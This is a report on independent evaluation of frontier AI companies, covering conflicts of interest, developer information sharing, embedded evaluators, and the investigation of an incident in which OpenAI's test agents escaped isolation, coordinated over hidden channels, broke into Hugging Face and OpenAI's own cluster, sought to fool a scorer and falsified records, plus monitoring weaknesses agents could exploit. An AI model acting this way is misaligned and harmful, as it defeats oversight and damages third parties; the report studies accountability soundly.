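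He traces the funding to billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities that help start evaluation groups. Much of the charitable money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good and has given heavily to work on AI risk. Staff also move among the companies, charities and evaluation groups. Guidelight's chief executive, for instance, previously worked at OpenAI and at a charity linked to effective altruism. A METR board member used to advise Transluce.

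Bak-Coleman asks whether a reasonable outsider would trust an evaluation less after learning of the ties, a test he takes from METR's conflict-of-interest policy. He does not accuse the people involved of bad faith. He asks readers to imagine an equivalent arrangement in the oil industry, with BP and Shell as the companies and a friendly foundation paying for the environmental inspectors.

The oil comparison is a fair test of public trust, and most people would probably distrust the equivalent arrangement in the oil industry. It is less useful for predicting the direction of any bias. A donor who holds shares in an AI company gains from reassuring findings. A donor who fears that AI will cause a catastrophe may prefer alarming ones, and an evaluator can have both kinds of donor, or one donor with both motives. Bak-Coleman documents the ties but does not identify an evaluation whose result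 they changed. Readers therefore have good reason to want fuller disclosure, but they cannot correct for bias by adjusting every finding in the same direction.

People involved in the Forum's project replied by pointing him to AEF-1. He read it and published his objections on 3 December. His fictional example involves an evaluator who has given his shares in a developer to his sister, is funded by his father's charity, and gets a job offer from the developer during the evaluation. He argues that no specific question on the checklist would catch any of this.

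The easiest gap to fix is that the AEF-1 employment question covers only current work, whereas the journal PNAS asks authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman found that a contributor to METR's report on four developers had recently left OpenAI, one of the four, and the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention this. A co-author of Transluce's mental health report, which evaluated GPT-4o, had earlier consulted for OpenAI and contributed to that model's system card. Adding a question about the past four years would take evaluators almost no effort. It would not stop anyone from taking part, which matters because the field has few qualified people, many of whom learned the work at a developer.

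Another gap in AEF-1 is that it bars control by the developer under test but not by its rivals, so OpenAI could in principle control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic. The closest real case Bak-Coleman cites is Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Anthropic invested in it in 2025, and OpenAI named it as an embedded assessor in November 2026. He acknowledges that the public announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. Members with ties to a competing manufacturer may discuss the affected recommendations but not vote on them.

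Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues, and that it allows donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. His comparison of its 19 pages with medical journal editors' one-page conflict policy is a weaker argument, because AEF-1 covers more than conflicts of interest.

His objection that is hardest to answer is that evaluators want to be invited back. An evaluator that needs a developer's permission for its next test has a reason to go easy on that developer in this one, whoever its donors are. Disclosing this doesn't help much, because nearly every report would carry the same note. The incentive would weaken only if someone other than the developer decided who gets access, and neither AEF-1 nor the letter can make that happen.

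### What developers tell each other

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks. It covers three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data
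- threats, such as people who are trying to gain unauthorised access to a model
- dangerous capabilities, such as help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, hacking, or acting autonomously

The members also agreed on how they may use the information they receive from each other. A company that receives another's collection of jailbreaks may use it to test and strengthen its own safeguards, but not to improve its products in general. These limits protect the sender's trade secrets and help members comply with antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. The Forum spent about a year working out the scope and legal protections with its members' lawyers.

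The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 its members had exchanged jailbreak collections, security vulnerabilities and safety protocols. The Forum had also used this material to write guidance for members on biology and cybersecurity prompts that have both legitimate and harmful uses. It says the exchange improved members' security, but does not give the number of reports or an example of a safeguard that changed. Outsiders therefore have only the companies' claim that the system works, though this may be unavoidable, since describing a fixed weakness can help someone find a similar one.

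Members have also used the Forum against competitors. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, the three companies were sharing information there to detect Chinese companies that copy their models through distillation. OpenAI confirmed its participation. The companies describe this as a security matter, because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. They also have a commercial interest, as American officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs US developers billions of dollars a year.

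Independent evaluators, government institutes and other developers, including xAI and the Chinese companies, were still outside the agreement in May 2026. The Forum planned to bring in other frontier developers first and to explore sharing with governments. An evaluator that finds the same jailbreak in three companies' models must therefore notify each company separately, and its contract with one may prevent it from telling the others. The companies, however, can share information about the jailbreak with each other without telling the evaluator.

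The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains why its members want to keep sharing information with each other separate from official reporting. Reporting means notifying an authority after a defined event, usually because a law requires it, while sharing is continuous and depends on trust. If telling a competitor about a near miss also triggered a duty to tell a regulator, companies would share less, so the Forum recommends leaving near misses and minor incidents mainly to voluntary channels.

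The argument is plausible, but it also suits the companies. Near misses are often the best early warning, and under this division a regulator might hear about them only if a developer chose to report them. A law could require companies to report near misses confidentially and forbid regulators to penalise them on the basis of those reports. This would address much of the Forum's worry while keeping the regulator informed.

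The Frontier Model Forum's newest project, described in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, is a proposal to score each cyber jailbreak on four points: how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it works for, how easily someone can use it, and how easily someone can discover it. The framework could help with disputes like the one over Fable 5, in which Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious a jailbreak was. Amazon, whose researchers reportedly found that jailbreak, helped write the framework, as did Anthropic.

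On such a scale, Anthropic would presumably have given the technique a low score for scope because it was narrow. The government might have scored it higher, but each side would have had to say which point it disagreed on. The Forum has not yet tested whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and it is taking public comments until 21 December 2026.

### What developers want from outside assessors

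In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum published its members' approach to third-party assessment, which distinguishes three purposes. The first is to confirm a developer's own work, for instance by rerunning a test, reviewing its design, or checking whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion that a model is safe. The second is to apply the assessor's own methods, as METR does, or to attack the safeguards. The third is to provide expertise the developer lacks, such as a biologist's help in designing a test.

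Each kind of assessment misses something. Someone who reviews only a test's design will not catch errors in how the company ran it. Rerunning the test can catch them, but requires a nearly identical model and the exact prompts and scoring rules. Someone who reads the safety argument learns how the developer meant its safeguards to work, but not how they hold up under attack. The Forum suggests that a developer combine these methods when a model nears a dangerous threshold, and accepts that a narrower check may be enough for a model far below one.

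On access and publication, the developers' 2025 report is far from what the evaluators' letter asked for a year later:

| | AI Evaluator Forum letter, September 2026 | Frontier Model Forum report, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Organisations that no frontier developer owns or governs | Outside parties, and for some open-ended tests the developer's own staff if they are independent enough |
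| Access | The same as senior staff who do comparable work | The minimum information necessary, with protection for training data and model weights |
| Publication | Findings and evidence, after a time-limited redaction process | Clear documentation and reporting of results, but no stated right to publish |
| Funding | Secure even after unflattering findings | A subject for future work |

The Frontier Model Forum described what its members did or were considering and said that it was not prescribing standards, whereas the letter makes demands. The letter concerns evaluators inside a company, who need more access than someone running a single test. The developers' position has also shifted since 2025, as their endorsement of embedded evaluators shows.

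Still, "minimum information necessary" is a workable rule only if both sides know in advance what is necessary. That is realistic when an assessor reruns a known test, but much harder when the assessor is looking for an unknown problem. A developer that decides alone what the assessor needs can, even unintentionally, withhold evidence of its own mistakes.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

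In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's public models. Both relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, and they published their findings in parallel that August.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than its own models overall, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to cooperate with harmful requests. Every model from either company except o3 showed some tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in a test of whether models invent facts. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more of the questions and made more mistakes.

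A rival developer has expertise and equipment that many outside evaluators lack. It has no commercial reason to be lenient and may have one to be harsh, though simultaneous publication discourages harshness because each company knows the other is about to publish too. The tests covered models that were already on sale, so the results could not affect the decision to release them. The tests also would not count as independent under the evaluators' letter, which excludes organisations that frontier developers own or govern.

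The companies called the exercise a pilot, and it is unclear whether they have repeated it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page, which runs to July 2026, lists no report of members testing one another's models, but two companies arranged the 2025 exercise between themselves, and a second could happen the same way.

### A standards body of the developers' own

OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

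*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a planned authority modeled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The new authority would set standards for testing AI models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

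Certification would give the authority more influence over evaluators than the AI Evaluator Forum has. It could raise standards by excluding incompetent auditors. It would also let the developers' organisation decide who is fit to check them, and an auditor who had angered a founder would have reason to worry about having its certification renewed. FINRA's members have a similar interest in lenient rules, but FINRA answers to a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and most brokerage firms that deal with the public must join. The companies had not said what their authority could do to a member that broke its rules.

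## Two outside investigations inside OpenAI in summer 2026

METR ran its earlier tests of OpenAI's models from outside the company, through an API. In July and August 2026, OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, work inside its offices on two overlapping projects. One was an investigation of an attack that OpenAI's AI agents had carried out on another company, and the other was a review of how OpenAI monitors its agents.

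### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models. It meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but they found ways to communicate, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly hoping to learn how to fool the test's automatic scorer. Most ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, and about 5 per cent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

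Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents only on 20 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and said so publicly the next day.

### METR's proposal for root-cause investigations

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR proposed on 28 July that developers keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. METR's May report on four developers had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions.

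Under the proposal, investigators would first establish what the agents did, how they reasoned, which safeguards were active and whether the agents deceived people. They would then look for the root cause, which is much harder to find because a transcript can show that an agent decided to cheat, and the reasons it wrote down, but not how the model acquired the tendency. To find that out, investigators would search the training data for similar episodes. They could also run an ablation, in which they remove part of the data, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour changes.

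METR also asked to run every model involved, read full transcripts and interview staff. It acknowledged that such an investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested that narrower ones could give the public the basic facts sooner.

### The scope of the Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI and METR agreed on 29 July to the narrower kind of investigation. OpenAI (2026) announced it the same day and said that METR and Redwood would publish the terms along with their findings. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist.

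Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, list the seven questions they could answer: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question, and the other six resembled questions in METR's proposal.

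It was reasonable to ask about the test, because its makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its programs are impossible to break into in the intended way, and impossible tasks push agents to look for ways to cheat. But the agreement covered this possible cause outside OpenAI and left out OpenAI's training. OpenAI addressed its training in its own report, and found that unauthorised communication and complex forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model. METR and Redwood didn't see that report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

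The agreement also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, how well OpenAI responded, and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July, choosing the end date because the last significant attack on Hugging Face took place that day. Nearly all the transcripts the researchers reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The period left out the agents' first unauthorised communication, in May, and most of their break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July.

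### Two days that became six

The researchers could study the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices. They had no direct access to the underlying systems, but could ask OpenAI for more data. They also could not run the internal model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

OpenAI had planned two days on site for the investigators. They started on the evening of 29 July with about 80 transcripts. When they asked for more, OpenAI supplied another 200 or so, along with a full copy of the agents' main message board, which arrived late on the last day. In the draft they submitted on 1 August, they said they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the data was.

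OpenAI invited the researchers back for 5 and 6 August to clarify this. They tested whether the transcripts were complete by picking 100 messages at random from the board and searching the transcripts for the agents that had written them. If the transcripts had been complete, they would have found nearly every message's author. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the researchers could match only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

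The researchers reported the gap, and OpenAI asked them back again for 15 and 16 August. It gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. OpenAI had assembled the earlier set by searching for signs of intrusion, which could favour the most dramatic cases. The new set included any agent that a simple search linked to the message board during the incident. The researchers repeated their test on the new set and found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and a likely author for six more. They concluded that they now had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

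The extra days changed the findings considerably. The researchers did not learn until mid-August that some agents had falsified parts of their own records in small tests. Cotra told The New York Times that the researchers understood the agents' complex organisation only on their last day on site. A report based on the original two days would have missed both findings and covered less than a third of the relevant activity.

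### The analysis and the free credits

As usual, METR took no payment, but it estimates that it used about $400,000 of free API credits in six days. OpenAI also raised the researchers' usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute over the three visits.

The researchers needed the credits because many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was involved in the attack, did most of the reading and produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis. The researchers checked what they could by hand.

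Wijk and colleagues describe several problems with the analysis agents. One missed a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. The agents also tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent in the attack had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to look again, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change. The researchers could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them, though they saw no specific case of it lying.

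A competitor's model would have removed the conflict of interest, but OpenAI would have had to send confidential transcripts to the competitor. An open model on OpenAI's own machines might have avoided both problems. Hugging Face had used open models to reconstruct the attack on its side, but the METR team had far more text to read and may have needed a stronger model.

Without AI, the researchers could not have done the work in the time they had. Some of their results are much more reliable than others. They checked in several ways that the transcripts were complete, but their counts of the agents' motives came from automatic classification that they had no time to inspect closely.

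### Quotations and redactions

The researchers gave OpenAI a private report with more than 100 quoted passages from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 quotations, citing its intellectual property. The researchers paraphrased other passages in curly brackets and marked any phrase whose meaning they were unsure of. They left out at least one passage, about falsified records, because it was not among the 30 and they did not understand it well enough to paraphrase it.

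OpenAI had agreed from the start that the researchers could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but it could remove any other non-public information. Each time it removed something, the two sides tried to agree on how to tell readers. For example, the published text includes a note that OpenAI removed some context about how it had trained and used the internal model.

The first page carries a redaction summary statement, in which evaluators declare whether a developer removed anything that mattered. According to this one, OpenAI redacted "no additional information that was important to our conclusions", apart from the removals noted in the text. METR had made a similar declaration about all four companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

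The statement matters most when the developer and the evaluators disagree. If a developer deletes a paragraph showing that its staff ignored a warning, and refuses to let the evaluators mention the deletion, the evaluators cannot reveal the paragraph, but they can change the statement to warn readers that important information is missing. This gives the developer a reason to accept a note about the deletion in the text instead. In METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, OpenAI could have blocked a conclusion based on non-public information without readers learning of it.

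A redaction summary statement has limits too. Readers must trust the evaluators' view of what is important, and the statement covers only what the developer removed from the report, not evidence the developer never supplied or criticism the evaluators softened themselves.

### METR's admission about its drafting

The researchers disclosed some of this softening in a footnote. They knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They added that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they stood by their substantive claims.

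OpenAI's comments were also not limited to confidentiality. In response, the researchers made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Two months earlier, METR had said that OpenAI's review did not change the conclusions or tone of METR's GPT-5.6 Sol post.

Bak-Coleman's argument that evaluators go easy on developers to get invited back rested mostly on incentives. The footnote is direct evidence that this incentive affected a real report, though the researchers did not say which passages it changed. The admission doesn't make the report's factual findings less credible, since many of them embarrassed OpenAI. But readers should give less weight to the researchers' choice of emphasis and their praise for the company's cooperation.

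### The dispute over OpenAI's restrictions

METR and Redwood published their 91-page report on 26 August, at the same time as OpenAI's own report, which was less than half as long and covered the whole two months. The New York Times published an investigation on 3 September, which The Indian Express republished as *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. It reported that OpenAI had dictated the terms, limited the scope to a single week and allowed the researchers into its offices for only a few days.

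The critics included Redwood's own chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, who told the Times that the investigation had covered a small part of the events, "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure probably revealed more about how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, rejected intellectual property as an excuse. She said makers of nuclear and aircraft systems also care about it and still give outsiders access.

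Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network compared the investigation to a plane crash inquiry and argued that the public would be furious if a manufacturer limited the scope in this way. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, agreed and called for a regulator that could compel companies to turn over evidence. Kahn also asked why OpenAI had not preserved about 10 per cent of the agents' logs.

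Wildeford's comparison, reported by Fortune (2026), also included wreckage that someone had destroyed before the investigators arrived. The evidence for that part of the comparison is weak. Wijk and colleagues attribute some of the missing activity to automatic resets of the agents' machines, and found that many transcripts ended early for reasons they could not establish. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues noticed no sign that it had. The missing tenth may show poor record-keeping, but nothing in the report suggests a cover-up.

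Criticism of the scope grew within days. Other researchers found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, apparently from OpenAI's agents, which had used it to communicate for weeks. On 9 September, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had given METR and Redwood any data on this site, why it had limited the period, and whether it had refused any of their requests. METR had proposed examining whether an incident belonged to a wider pattern, but the agreement excluded that question, so people without access to OpenAI were left to discover the German site.

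Another senator, Josh Hawley, accused OpenAI of not giving the outside investigators more details and resources, according to CyberScoop. OpenAI replied that it had conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report. Representative Greg Casar had asked OpenAI for the agents' logs. OpenAI instead pointed him to several documents, including METR and Redwood's report, and Casar called the response insufficient. OpenAI could therefore respond to an elected official's request for evidence by citing a voluntary investigation whose scope it had set.

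The investigators were more positive. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, called the exercise an "excellent precedent" and thanked OpenAI for sharing about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. The joint report adds that OpenAI's staff were forthcoming and made time for questions while their own investigation was still under way. Greenblatt also acknowledged the study's limits, joking on social media that its reliance on AI had made it a "slop-vestigation". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) echoed this remark about quality when it questioned the study's completeness.

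The investigators have a good case that the report was worth doing. The Times called it the most comprehensive account so far, and it included facts that OpenAI had little reason to publicise. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's own report gave few examples of the agents' messages, while METR and Redwood showed in detail how the agents had organised themselves. OpenAI could have refused outside investigators, but it doubled and then tripled their time when they reported gaps.

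Their case for using the terms as a precedent is weaker. OpenAI extended the short time it had first allowed, and the extra visits closed most of the gaps in the data, but the scope never widened. OpenAI did not have to extend the time, so a developer that followed the original plan could end a similar investigation after two days and still say it had invited independent researchers. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its account of the breach, including the parts METR and Redwood could not study. But CrowdStrike was advising OpenAI and had no agreement like METR's to publish its own findings.

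### The review of OpenAI's monitoring

OpenAI's other project with METR and Redwood began on 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack, and ended on 11 August. Each nonprofit sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its AI agents for misaligned behaviour. METR and Redwood made the review public on 22 October, and CNA published a Reuters report on it the same day.

The researchers had access to OpenAI's internal code and documentation and to some of its technical staff. They had deeper access to OpenAI's systems than the Hugging Face team, which could only ask for data. OpenAI employees accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers worked on company devices that never left the premises. These controls resemble those that Hurel and colleagues recommend for protecting a developer's secrets.

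| | Hugging Face investigation | Monitoring review |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days on site over three visits, 29 July to 16 August | Three weeks, 21 July to 11 August |
| Researchers | Two from METR, one from Redwood | One from METR, one from Redwood |
| Access | Transcripts, the agents' messages, interviews with nine OpenAI researchers | Internal code, documentation, some technical staff |
| What OpenAI received | A private report with over 100 quoted reasoning passages | A private report of 61 pages |
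| What the public received | 91 pages, ten days after the last visit | A broad summary, about ten weeks after the review ended |
| Redactions | OpenAI could remove non-public information; a summary statement covered important removals | OpenAI could remove sensitive information; the evaluators could not disclose removals on their own |

The reviewers found several weaknesses that could have let agents avoid monitoring or bypass security restrictions. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. They assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it during the review.

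METR and Redwood had agreed in advance to publish only a broad summary. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find OpenAI monitoring system vulnerabilities*, the pilot was meant to show what deep access for outside researchers could look like, not to give the public a full picture of the monitoring system. Keeping the details private makes sense because a precise account of a monitor's weaknesses could help attackers, or a misbehaving model, get around it.

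That reason does not justify hiding that OpenAI made redactions. Saying that OpenAI had removed something important would reveal almost nothing about a vulnerability, and METR had published such statements before. Without such a statement, readers of the October summary cannot tell whether it leaves out a conclusion the evaluators considered essential.

The secrecy also makes one of OpenAI's public claims harder to assess. OpenAI had not been running its chain-of-thought monitors on the tests that led to the attack, but it said in August that its current system would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The monitoring review is the most relevant outside work, though it covered an earlier version of the system. The detailed evidence is in the 61 pages that OpenAI received. METR and Redwood said they expected future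 evaluations to be more transparent.

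## Evaluators embedded at Anthropic

METR and Redwood worked inside OpenAI for days or weeks. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic went further by giving a team of outside evaluators laptops, office space and access to internal systems. This followed public promises that Anthropic and OpenAI made in September.

### The September pledges

In an essay published on 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. He also proposed bringing outside evaluators into the companies. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, he wanted those evaluators to be free to release their main findings "without editorial control". Within days OpenAI endorsed a similar principle, "editorial independence" for assessors.

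OpenAI also set out conditions for developers and assessors, who would agree on scope and access before testing and disclose methods and conflicts of interest. Assessors would control their findings, but developers could still protect sensitive information, and the conditions did not specify who decides what counts as sensitive.

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain that "super intelligence" here is just Trump's preferred name for AI. The accord describes four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* summarises:

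1. Each company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, in training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix any problems.
3. The company works with an outside evaluator to assess whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside evaluators.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the third commitment, which is to collaborate "with an independent external auditor or evaluator" on an assessment of the company's controls. A developer could arguably satisfy this commitment by hiring a firm to check that its monitors work and alert the right staff, without letting anyone test a model.

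None of the four layers mentions publication. But the fourth gives outside evaluators a route to the board, which the AI Evaluator Forum had asked for in its open letter 11 days earlier.

The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it names no auditors, sets no standard for what they must test and puts no agency in charge. The accord leaves the terms to private contracts. Its significance was mainly political, because it made outside evaluation acceptable to the administration. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* reports that administration officials had distrusted the best-qualified evaluators because many have ties to effective altruism. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience" but attended the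 lunch where the executives signed.

### The October talks over publication

Those contracts were already under negotiation. In mid-October Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October.

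The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would carry trade secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion was to have the developer's staff observe the evaluators. This could make employees less candid, and it is hard to reconcile with the open letter's demand for one-to-one conversations with staff.

Another proposal would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Its drawbacks depend on whether the ban applies to individuals or to whole organisations. METR started a study at Anthropic on 12 August, and its researchers made their last visit to OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation on 15 and 16 August. A ban on whole organisations would have forced METR to choose between the two developers, and few other groups could have taken over the work it gave up.

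Both companies disputed parts of the account. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and choice of what to publish. But it confirmed that it reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while they learned how its models operate and built a working relationship.

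OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. That does not match the terms of the monitoring review METR and Redwood published later that month, which barred them from disclosing removals on their own. OpenAI had agreed to those terms in the summer, so its practice may have changed by October.

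Developers sometimes have legitimate reasons for redaction. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. If a new training method made a model better at hiding its intentions, for example, an evaluator would want to describe the method and the developer would want to keep it from competitors. The contract would determine whether the evaluator could publish the description.

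### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic published its answer on 15 October. It is developing three tiers of outside evaluator, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Limited access for narrowly scoped investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information than in the first tier | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can publicly challenge the redactions |
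| Third | Close to that of an employee | Similar rights to the second tier |

The important difference is between the first tier and the second. A first-tier evaluator that found something alarming might be unable to publish anything about it. A second-tier evaluator could publish its conclusion and, if Anthropic removed the evidence, tell readers that it disagreed with the removal.

SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the company's own assessment of the catastrophic risks from its models. SecureBio had already published a pilot review of the previous risk report. Anthropic's approval right goes beyond what SecureBio's published policy normally allows a developer.

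Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review. The company can therefore read a critical assessment before deciding whether to offer the assessor better terms. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence, described this sort of pressure to Reuters, saying evaluators have privileged access but know "that it comes at a cost".

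Anthropic has a reasonable case for giving new evaluators less access until it learns whether they can keep secrets, but this does not explain why it also needs to approve what they write. A right to redact would protect its secrets, and hazardous biological details, just as well. The first tier also falls short of Amodei's promise of publication "without editorial control", unless that promise covered only evaluators with deeper access.

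### Accenture's Faculty

Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic announced. The September plan covered tests of models' abilities, attacks on their safeguards, and assessments of whether models behave as intended. The two companies had not yet settled what Faculty could see or how it would report its findings. In October, Anthropic said its partnerships other than METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

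Faculty's main problem is that it belongs to Accenture, a large consultancy that advises other companies on adopting AI and can earn money when they build their businesses around models such as Claude. A finding that Claude was unsafe could put off those clients. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter excludes evaluators that have other significant business with a frontier developer, so Faculty would qualify only if Accenture had no such business with Anthropic. Neither company has published terms that would let outsiders check this.

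Anthropic also chose Faculty. Experts told Reuters that being chosen by the company is a concern for every evaluator Anthropic and OpenAI bring in. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, responded in general terms that evaluators "are only useful if people can trust what they report", and that independence and transparency are critical.

A consultancy does avoid one criticism of METR. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a polemic in a conservative outlet, points out that METR has links with effective altruism and grew out of the Alignment Research Center, whose leader, Paul Christiano, was Amodei's housemate and his colleague at OpenAI. These ties are a fair reason to want disclosure, though the article does not identify a METR finding that they affected. Choosing between the two means weighing METR's personal and ideological ties against Accenture's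 commercial interests. Employing both would help, as long as each could publish its disagreements with the other.

### The terms for METR's six staff

METR has the deepest access of any outside evaluator at Anthropic and is so far the only one in the third tier. Six of its employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, a summary of TechCrunch's report.

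Company laptops help METR and also protect Anthropic, because evaluators who use them have less need to copy sensitive material to METR's systems. METR's *Updates* page discloses two security incidents at METR in 2026. In one, attackers stole an API key for public models, and in the other they probed METR's publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

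Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly question a redaction and describe its nature without revealing what Anthropic removed. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and be open about redactions and limits on access. The published terms clearly meet the proposal on redactions but set no deadline for publication.

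News reports differ on whether Anthropic can withhold some information from METR or only redact it from METR's report. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, an early Reuters story, lists customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture as things Anthropic may redact. Reuters' later version describes customer data, privileged information and model architecture as off limits. Under the first version, METR could study an architecture and use what it learned in its conclusions while keeping the details out of its report, whereas under the second it could not see the architecture at all. The difference could matter if, for example, a new architecture let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, so that monitors could not read it.

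### Can six people cover a whole developer?

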